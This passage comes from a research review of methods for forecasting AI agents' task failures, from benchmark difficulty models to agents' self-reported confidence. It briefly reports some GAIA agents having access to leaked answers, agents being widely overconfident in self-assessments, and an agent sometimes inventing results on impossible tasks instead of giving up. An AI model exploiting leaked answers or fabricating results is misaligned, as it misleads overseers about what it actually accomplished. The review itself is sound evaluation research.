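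A new agent's results are much easier to predict on tasks that other agents have already tried. On SWE-bench Verified, ranking runs only by how often other agents had solved the task gave an AUROC of 0.852. Adding the abilities of the new agent's model and scaffold, each estimated from other model-scaffold combinations, raised it to 0.930. This helps an owner who has kept records of recurring work, unless the new agent's model appears nowhere in them, since the method can't then estimate that model's ability.

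If an agent's ability hasn't been estimated, its owner can estimate it by testing the agent on a few well-chosen tasks. The most informative tasks are those where the agent's estimated chance of passing is closest to 50%, since an expected pass or failure adds little information. Ge and colleagues tried this with 30 new pairings of familiar models and scaffolds. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, their ability estimates were off by 0.79 units on average. Testing on randomly chosen tasks took about ten attempts to reach the same accuracy. An error of that size turns a true 50% chance into a forecast of 31% or 69%. For a single agent, it shifts every forecast in the same direction, which worsens calibration but doesn't change the AUROC.

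### Why an identical forecast for every task can score above 0.7

The baseline of Ge and colleagues gives each agent one forecast for all tasks, which has an AUROC of 0.5 for any single agent. The baseline scores between 0.66 and 0.73 because they compute AUROC over the runs of many agents together. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows how this happens.

Take a successful run by agent a on task t and a failed run by agent a′ on task t′. The predictor ranks the pair correctly if the success has the larger gap between ability and predicted difficulty:

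θ(a) − predicted β(t) > θ(a′) − predicted β(t′)

If the predicted difficulty is the same for every task, it cancels from the comparison, leaving only the agents' abilities, θ(a) > θ(a′). The AUROC is then the chance that a random success comes from a more capable agent than a random failure does. That chance is well above one half because more capable agents succeed more often.

Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak one solves 40. Their 120 successes and 80 failures form 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. A predictor that uses only each agent's overall ability ranks the 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs in which the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed correctly. It misranks the 40 × 20 = 800 pairs in which the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. The remaining 4,000 pairs compare two runs by the same agent, so they are ties and count as half. The AUROC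 is (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600, or 0.71, even though the predictor can't help either agent's owner decide which tasks to check.

Krsteski and Meyer measured the effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which 497 agents had attempted in various combinations. Assigning every task the same difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, because the predictions could then also separate runs on easy benchmarks from runs on hard ones. Using each task's own fitted difficulty gave 0.937. Shuffling those difficulties among the tasks gave 0.610, which is worse than giving every task the same difficulty, because the shuffled values misrank some pairs of runs that agent ability alone would have ranked correctly.

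The AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified therefore looks much better than it is. If we measure from the baseline instead of from 0.5, the method covers 54% of the distance to the oracle on that benchmark, 41% on SWE-bench Pro, 35% on GSO and 30% on Terminal-Bench. With only the problem statement and the code, it covers none of the distance on GSO and about a third on the other three benchmarks. These shares slightly understate how well the method does, because the oracle had access to the results it was predicting and no real forecast could match it.

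Testing one agent at a time avoids the problem. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed a single agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, on 45,769 coding tasks that it had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. It passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks, failed every attempt on 32.5% and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. Al-Haque and Johnson used 54 simple measurements of the tasks, such as the number of files in the repository and the length of the bug report, to predict the outcome with an AUROC of 0.863.

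This is strong evidence that tasks differ predictably in difficulty for one agent, but an owner should expect weaker predictions. One of the most useful measurements was the number of separate places the reference solution edits, which nobody knows beforehand. The label was also the overall result of several attempts, which luck affects less than a single run. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 from each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split them into training and test sets without keeping each repository's tasks together. A count of files can then identify the repository, so the predictor can learn that the agent does badly there. That would help a team that always works on the same code, but not on a new project.

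### Ranking tasks within a benchmark

Krsteski and Meyer prefer to leave agents out of the score. They rank tasks by predicted difficulty and by fitted difficulty, then compare the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also rescale difficulties within each benchmark, so that predicting which benchmark is harder does not improve the score.

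Krsteski and Meyer's predictors work from a description of the task, its environment and the actions available to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes some reasoning about the task, and small open models then process that text. At each token (a word or part of a word), those models give probabilities for what might come next, and the spread (entropy) of those probabilities measures how surprising the text is likely to be. The idea is that reasoning about a hard task should be less predictable. They estimate that this uses about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running ten agents on each task.

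The length of the description alone had a rank correlation of 0.086 with difficulty, and entropy from one small model had a correlation of 0.193. All the features together reached 0.399 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training. If difficulties and predictions both follow a bell curve and an agent solves half its tasks, a rank correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.7 for that agent, and one of 0.225 to about 0.6 at best.

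A second analysis compared several kinds of regression. On familiar benchmarks, ridge regression picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its accuracy fell to 60%. Its rank correlation there averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between benchmarks, so its ranking was probably useless on some of them. A random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, performed best on familiar benchmarks and worst on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the flexible methods were partly learning the wording of each benchmark's tasks.

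Results were similar in a larger collection. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks and 745 agents, and predicted the difficulty of 9,299 tasks from embeddings of their text. Across all benchmarks, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.508 with fitted difficulty, only slightly above the 0.465 for a baseline that gives each task its benchmark's average. Within benchmarks, the correlation was 0.298, or 0.263 when the embedding covered only the instructions and excluded information such as the correct answer. The baseline scored −0.081 within benchmarks, probably because when a benchmark's held-out tasks happen to be hard, the training tasks that determine its average are easier.

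The difficulty that all these methods try to predict depends on both the work and how a benchmark grades it. On a benchmark of legal tasks in the Messier collection, agents passed 0.17% of runs under the official rule that every check must succeed, and would have passed 30% under a rule requiring half of the checks. Nearly every task counts as too hard under the official rule, though the agents do a fair amount of the work correctly.

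Faulty tests and leaked answers also affect fitted difficulty, and Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for them where predictions are badly wrong. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had already flagged in an audit. Agents solved one Django task only 9% of the time, which made it 1.46 standard deviations harder than average, although the prediction from its text was close to average. The audit had found that the problem statement omitted necessary information. Agents solved another Django task 72% of the time, more often than predicted from its text, and OpenAI had discussed it as a case where models might have seen the answer in training. Two hand-picked cases can't show how often such a check would work, but they do show that a forecast from a task's text can be wrong about the benchmark result and still be right about how hard the task should have been.

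### Scales of demand

Ge and colleagues used ratings that describe coding tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to write scales that would apply to any task. Each of their 18 scales runs from 0 to "5+", with written criteria for every level. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. A nineteenth measure is how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

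A language model applied these criteria to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 other language models and measured each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it would succeed half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one should expect the model to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. The method can therefore represent particular weaknesses like agent A's, which the Rasch model can't. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

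For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, using the 19 measurements as input. They compared it with a version of the language model LLaMA that they had trained to predict success from the question's text:

| Questions predicted | AUROC, demand scales | AUROC, trained LLaMA | ECE, demand scales | ECE, trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
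| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Because each forest predicts one model's results, differences in ability between models can't raise the AUROC, but differences between benchmarks can, as they did when Krsteski and Meyer gave every task its benchmark's average difficulty. A forest can score well above 0.5 by identifying questions that resemble those in an easy benchmark, even if it can't predict which of that benchmark's questions the model will miss.

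The scales predict failure better than the trained LLaMA on unfamiliar tasks, and the forest takes seconds to train, while LLaMA took 300 hours on one graphics processor. The averages hide weaker predictions for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

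All 15 are language models answering questions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks test work like an agent's. The results may not carry over to agents, which can fail in ways that have little to do with the demands of their instructions, for example by misreading a tool's output at the thirtieth step. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but there seems to be no published test of the scales on agents. The closest evidence comes from the ratings that Ge and colleagues used, whose AUROC also fell on new benchmarks.

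### Human completion time as a single predictor

A much simpler predictor is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success for tasks of any human length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use the curve to define a model's 50% time horizon, the human time of tasks on which it succeeds half the time. If T is the horizon and t the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

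P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ T)^k)

where k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation for this shape. In the Bradley–Terry model of contests, each side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both sides' strengths. If a task's strength as an opponent is proportional to its length, an agent's odds of success halve whenever the length doubles, which gives the formula above with k equal to 1. A rival explanation is that an agent has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The two predictions are close for short tasks and diverge for long ones. An agent with a one-hour horizon would solve 15-minute tasks 80% of the time under the contest model and 84% under constant risk, but four-hour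 tasks 20% and 6% of the time, respectively. The curve needs k as an adjustable number because people measure task lengths imprecisely.

*BRIDGE* (2026) relates human time to task difficulty in a two-parameter version of IRT, in which tasks differ both in difficulty and in how sharply success improves with ability. On METR's tasks, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). Each unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. For a task of standard sharpness, k is therefore 1 ÷ ln 2.26, or about 1.23. An agent that solves 80% of tasks of some length should then solve about 63% of tasks twice as long and 42% of tasks four times as long.

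Krsteski and Meyer found a much weaker connection. On 1,676 tasks with recorded human times, the rank correlation between those times and the times predicted from fitted difficulty was 0.42. One likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks range from a few seconds of human work to many hours, so almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate the shortest from the longest. A collection with more tasks of similar length is harder to rank.

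How well human time separates an agent's successes from its failures also depends on how widely the tasks vary in length. METR doesn't appear to have published an AUROC for its curves, but one can be calculated from them for a given set of tasks. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and k at 1.23, ranking tasks by human time gives an AUROC of 0.91 if the curve is exactly right and the set has equal numbers of tasks that take a person 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. If the tasks instead take 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, the AUROC is 0.68. Human time would therefore tell an owner much more if her agent handles everything from typing corrections to week-long projects than if it handles similar tickets all day. She also has to estimate the time herself, because nobody measures how long a person takes on a task before giving it to an agent.

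### People's own forecasts

There is very little evidence on how well people can predict an agent's failures. A proper test would ask them for probabilities on many separate tasks before an agent attempted any, then calculate the AUROC of their predictions. The closest so far is a small survey by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

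Twelve collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. They gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and the reviewers rejected both papers. Their median was 60% for the more modest outcome that the agent would find something of interest to the original researchers, which it did. Both medians were on the right side of 50%, but with two papers by one agent this could easily be luck.

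The collaborators were less successful at predicting how the agent would fail. Nine of the eleven who answered expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but it completed all the engineering except for one fault in its scaffold that people had to repair. Seven of eleven expected it to cherry-pick results or search the data for a publishable one. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misconduct of this kind, and were surprised that the agent gave up its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Ten of twelve correctly expected it to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't, and the agent rejected promising ideas after small, inadequate experiments. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold but not the two research questions, so they were forecasting what agents can do in general and couldn't predict which of the two papers would be worse.

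## Asking the agent for its chance of success

An agent's owner can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. This requires no reference solution or records of earlier runs, and it costs almost nothing when the agent has just finished the task. Rabanser and colleagues studied this method because they think it is the only one open to most customers. Companies don't usually show customers the internal activations of their leading models. Training a separate predictor takes graded runs from each model, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay.

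### Confidence after the work is done

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and planned five runs of each. On τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes only if the final database matches the answer key exactly.

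After each run, with the whole conversation still in view, a final prompt asked the agent to consider factors such as whether it had met errors and how clear the task was, then give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. If the program couldn't read a number in the reply, it estimated one from the errors in the run, so some of the recorded confidences may not be the agent's own.

Calibration improved noticeably from older to newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The table draws on the Princeton tracker's pages for individual agents, which give the τ-bench figures. The pages used are *Claude 3 Haiku*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2*, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* and *GPT-5.5*. The "xhigh" setting makes the model reason for longer.

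| Agent | Model released | Accuracy | Calibration (1 − ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.329 | 0.411 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 42.3% | 0.529 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.728 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | December 2025 | 67.7% | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.890 | 0.720 |

These AUROCs are very uncertain. GPT-5.5's published accuracy and consistency score match three runs of each task, not five, with both successes and failures on only 5 of the 26 tasks. Because runs of the same task usually had the same result, the effective sample is probably closer to the 26 tasks than to the 78 runs. With 26 independent cases, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of 0.49 to 0.95 for GPT-5.5's AUROC.

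The gap of 0.31 between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 is 1.7 standard errors if the repeated runs add no information, and 3.1 if every run is independent. Some improvement over two years is therefore likely, especially since Rabanser and colleagues found it across many models. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

Despite the improving trend on τ-bench, confidence is still not useful there for most agents. Rabanser and colleagues plotted how accuracy changes when an owner accepts only the tasks with the highest confidence. On τ-bench, this was better than accepting tasks at random only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. On GAIA, it was modestly better than random for most agents, even though newer models had not improved there.

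The highest-ranked agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has an accuracy of 68.5%, a calibration score of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.80. If each question is counted once, the interval for that AUROC runs from about 0.73 to 0.87, so the agent's confidence scores clearly separate some of its failures from its successes. This may be partly because the agent gives higher confidence to GAIA's simple lookups than to its long, complicated questions.

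Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench agents may be learning to judge their chance of success from the simulated customer's reactions. A GAIA agent gets no such feedback, and a web page can mislead it without causing an error it would notice.

Some GAIA agents also had access to the answers. The Princeton team found the correct answer in a file that the agent could reach, file paths that revealed the benchmark's name, and websites that hosted the answers. An agent that copied an answer would be right and have good reason to be confident, which raises both accuracy and AUROC. The scaffold also had a fault that made the agent fail every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet. Someone who had seen the error message it produced could have predicted these failures without understanding the tasks. The team fixed these problems for the final version of the study, so comparing scores from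 before and after the fixes would be misleading.

The newest models on the tracker date from April and May 2026. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model, and the trend may have changed since.

### Faulty answer keys

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found faults in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the reduced version, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. Other tasks were ambiguous, or required changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

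Suppose a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent correctly refuses and reports 95% confidence that it succeeded. If the answer key wrongly lists a cancellation as the correct outcome, the run counts as a failure and the agent looks overconfident. The run also lowers the agent's AUROC, because the agent reported higher confidence on this supposed failure than on most of its successes.

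The size of the effect on AUROC is easy to work out in a simple case. If a share m of the recorded failures are really successes, with the same spread of confidence as the other successes, comparing one of them with a recorded success is a coin toss. The measured AUROC is then

measured AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 0.5

GPT-5.2 (xhigh) had an AUROC of 0.747 on the 26 sound tasks and 0.623 on all 50, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the original version. Under the formula, mislabelling half of the recorded failures would cause a drop of that size. The 24 excluded tasks could also be harder to judge, which may explain some of the drop.

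The agent's calibration score was 0.810 and its accuracy 67.7% on the 26 tasks, compared with 0.676 and 51.6% on all 50. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 0.87 on the 26 tasks and 0.84 on all 50, so nearly all the apparent loss of calibration came from the lower pass rate. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version has a warning about the 24 faulty tasks, but many older τ-bench results have no such warning.

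### Before the run and after it

On τ-bench and GAIA, the agents rated work they had already finished. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether a model estimates its chance of success better when it sees the finished work or only the task. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. A fresh copy of the same model then made each estimate.

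The copy that estimated before the run could read the task description and search the code, but couldn't run or change anything. The copy that estimated afterwards saw the finished patch in place and could explore the code around it. A third version had the same information, but was prompted to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the AUROCs, with the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report.

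| Model (success rate) | Before the run | After the run | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |

The estimates were far too high. After seeing its patches, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of them passed. Claude's average estimate was 61% and its pass rate was 27%, while Gemini's were 77% and 22%. Before the run, Gemini's average estimate was 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank one task below another. Across all methods and models, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for passing patches were below 30%.

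All the estimates in the table have worse Brier scores than an owner would get by forecasting the agent's base rate (its past pass rate) for every task, even though the copies that made the estimates had read the code. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the base rate would score 0.23, and the model's estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.40. For Gemini, the base rate would score 0.17, and the model's estimates scored between 0.51 and 0.77.

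Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. But faulty tests can't explain all of the overconfidence. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch on 30 of the 100 tasks, the true success rates would be 65%, 57% and 52%, still below the average estimates of 73%, 61% and 77%. Faulty tests could also make the estimates look worse at separating successes from failures than they are. If 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 recorded failures were really successes, the AUROC of its estimates after the run would rise from 0.58 to about 0.65, according to the formula for mislabelled runs.

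All three models predicted success slightly better before the run than after it, when they had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a neat patch makes the model overlook how hard the task is. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the copy gave a 45% chance of success because nobody could be sure of the setting's internal name without looking it up. After the run, it saw a tidy patch whose logic seemed sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. However, none of the three differences is statistically significant. The results for all three models also come from the same 100 tasks, so a few odd tasks could have pushed them all in the same direction.

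Taking the higher of the two estimates gave GPT-5.2-Codex an AUROC of 0.68 and Claude 0.65, the best in the study for each, but made both even more overconfident. Taking the lower estimate reduced their overconfidence but also reduced their AUROCs, to 0.57 and 0.54. Gemini's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 either way. Because the study had so few tasks, an owner should test taking the higher estimate on her own work before adopting it as a rule.

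A model's overconfidence can't be due mainly to favouring work that resembles its own. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

### Confidence during the run

Kaddour and colleagues also showed a copy of the model the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run and asked for an estimate each time. The first number in each cell is the average estimate and the second is the AUROC:

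| Model | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 0.53 | 63%, 0.51 | 47%, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 0.62 | 37%, 0.52 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 0.49 | 80%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.64 |

The estimates fell as the runs went on, but they fell about as much in runs that later passed as in runs that later failed. Claude's estimates dropped by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, a small difference in the wrong direction for predicting failure. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successes the interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.78.

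Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 between the first and second estimates, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The ECE improved because Claude lowered its estimate for every run, and most runs on these tasks fail. Someone who looked only at calibration would have thought the extra evidence was helping.

An owner also couldn't use these estimates in quite this form, because she doesn't know when a run has reached 25% of its length until it has ended.

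Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, avoided this problem by counting tool calls. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude set-ups 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Each agent had to state its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. For most of the models, the estimates did not improve as the agent became familiar with the task, although the researchers had expected them to.

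Every model was overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident during its runs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC rose over the first few calls because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they were failing. For several, AUROC partly recovered when the final question asked them to think back over the work.

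AUROC mostly rose steadily for the OpenAI models, except for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Only four of the ten set-ups ended with significantly better discrimination than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models did no better than the others on calibration or discrimination. That makes it less likely that longer reasoning caused the high AUROC of GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench, although the models and tasks differ.

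Even the steady rise among OpenAI models is hard to interpret. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all later steps, so the figure for the fortieth call mixes finished and unfinished runs. If easy tasks end sooner and agents become more confident as they finish, AUROC will rise even if no agent gets better at spotting a failing attempt.

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Confidence fell during the run in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but mostly stayed high or rose in Barkan and colleagues'. The most likely reason is who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which could see all its earlier estimates and may have been reluctant to abandon them. Kaddour and colleagues asked a newcomer to judge unfinished work, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. An unfinished patch doesn't yet fix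 the bug, and a newcomer may mistake that for a sign that the run will fail. The studies also used different models and benchmarks, so we can't be sure of this explanation until someone asks both questions about the same runs.

### Asking the model to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt in Kaddour and colleagues' study made the estimates less optimistic. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini. The share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%.

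In one case, the bug-hunting prompt clearly led the model to a real fault. The task, for the online book catalogue Open Library, required search results to include a new identifier, and the patch failed. With the ordinary prompt, the model judged the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. With the bug-hunting prompt, it followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

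Lower estimates aren't necessarily more informative, however, because lowering every estimate equally leaves their ranking unchanged. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for failing patches (12 points) as for passing ones (11 points), and its AUROC didn't improve.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues got an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30 by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates. Platt scaling doesn't improve the ranking, but it lets an owner with some graded runs correct GPT's overconfidence without paying for the longer bug-finding review. That review cost an average of $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

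The prompt may have helped the other two models more. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failing patches and 8 for passing ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The larger drops for failing patches would explain why Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57. Neither increase is significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18). It would be reasonable to try the prompt with Claude, but the evidence comes from only 27 successes and 73 failures.

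The bug-finding reviewers also disagreed with each other more. Before the run, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, mostly because they nearly always predicted success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases, so an owner who relied on their agreement would still be wrong most of the time.

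### Whether newer models judge themselves better

Barkan and colleagues tested this on a larger set of simpler tasks, 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked models for the chance of solving each problem in a single attempt, and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. The model then wrote its solution in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that had it, so that they couldn't solve the problem before giving an estimate.

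All the models were overconfident, but most could rank the problems better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and AUROC tended to rise. Neither the GPT models nor Meta's Llama models showed such a trend. However, the Claude models' AUROC started low, and most of them still had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

These results are more precise than the ones from τ-bench or SWE-bench Pro because they cover more problems. If a model solves about half of 1,140 problems and has an AUROC of 0.65, the confidence interval is only about 0.03 on either side, so the large differences between families are unlikely to be due to luck. However, the models had no tools and gave a single answer, so the results show how well a model can predict its success on a short piece of code and provide little evidence about a run of fifty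 steps. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models chose which paid coding contracts to accept, and there too, optimistic estimates led to poor decisions.

Princeton's results allow a rough check on whether newer agents look better calibrated only because they solve more tasks. Across the 15 agents on its tracker, accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with calibration and 0.53 with AUROC. We would expect this pattern if most agents state high confidence whether they succeed or fail, since that confidence is more often correct for agents that solve more tasks.

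That account fits the τ-bench results almost perfectly. If all five agents in the τ-bench table were overconfident throughout, as assumed earlier for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.2, their average confidences were all between 0.87 and 0.91, even though accuracy almost quadrupled in two years.

On GAIA, accuracy can't be the only thing that changed. The top agent solves 68.5% of the questions and has an ECE of 0.03, so its average confidence must be within three points of 68.5%. If its average confidence were 88%, its calibration score would be at most 0.81, instead of 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. When a model's confidence is already too low, higher accuracy alone can't improve its calibration.

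Some newer models therefore seem to state more realistic probabilities, at least on questions like GAIA's. Rabanser and colleagues think the companies may be training for this but can't confirm it because the companies don't publish the details.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Some of the tasks that agents fail are impossible. Chen and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether an agent can recognize such tasks. They made ordinary tasks impossible by changing something essential. In one, the agent has to recover eleven database records, but only five ever existed. Others had contradictory requirements or contained "traps", obstacles that the agent could only discover after starting work. The researchers kept the original tasks in the test so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

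A GPT-5.5 agent estimated the chance that each task was possible. Its AUROC was 0.890 on command-line tasks, with an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.97, and 0.631 on customer-service tasks. The command-line figure is the highest AUROC for stated confidence in this section, but judging whether a task is possible is easier than predicting success, since an agent may still fail a task it knows is possible.

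Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 30, of which 10 were impossible. If it recognizes all the impossible tasks but can't distinguish between the rest, it ranks a third of its failures below every success, and the other failures tie with the successes. Its AUROC for success is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.67, which is only about the level of the better results on SWE-bench Pro. If none of the tasks were impossible, this ability wouldn't help it predict failures, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

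The agent also didn't always stop when it recognized that a task was impossible. In a first test on 64 blocked command-line tasks, it identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%). There were only 26 tasks (40.6%) where it also avoided making up a result, formally gave up and stated the right reason. Part of the gap comes from the strict rules for giving up, but an owner who relied on the agent to stop when it saw a problem would often have been disappointed.

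Chen and colleagues then used a program to search for better scaffolds while leaving the model unchanged. One search rewarded only correct refusals. On new customer-service tasks, the resulting agent's AUROC for feasibility rose from 0.631 to 0.858, but the share of possible tasks that it solved fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. Another search rewarded both refusing blocked tasks and solving possible ones, and its agent reached an AUROC of 0.825 while still solving 59.4% of possible tasks. The second agent therefore solved about twice as many possible tasks as the first with a similar AUROC, although each solve rate comes from one run of 32 possible tasks.

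Tasks with traps remained the hardest, and neither search produced an agent that correctly handled any of the 11 new ones in customer service. A forecast before the run can't help much with these tasks, because the evidence appears only after the agent has begun. Asking the agent to reconsider seems more promising. After one neutral request to think again, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments about customer-service tasks and changed only 2.5% of its right ones to wrong. It had sometimes gathered new evidence in the meantime, so the request may not explain all of the improvement.

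### Why one model can look both well calibrated and overconfident

Claude Opus 4.5 was notably well calibrated in Rabanser and colleagues' tests on GAIA. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the same model overestimated its patches' chance of success by 34 percentage points. Both results can be right, because an average estimate of 61% is nearly correct if a model solves 60% of the tasks but far too high if it solves 27%. An owner therefore can't assume that good calibration on a benchmark will carry over to her own tasks.

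The difference in base rates can't explain the AUROCs in the same way, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are.

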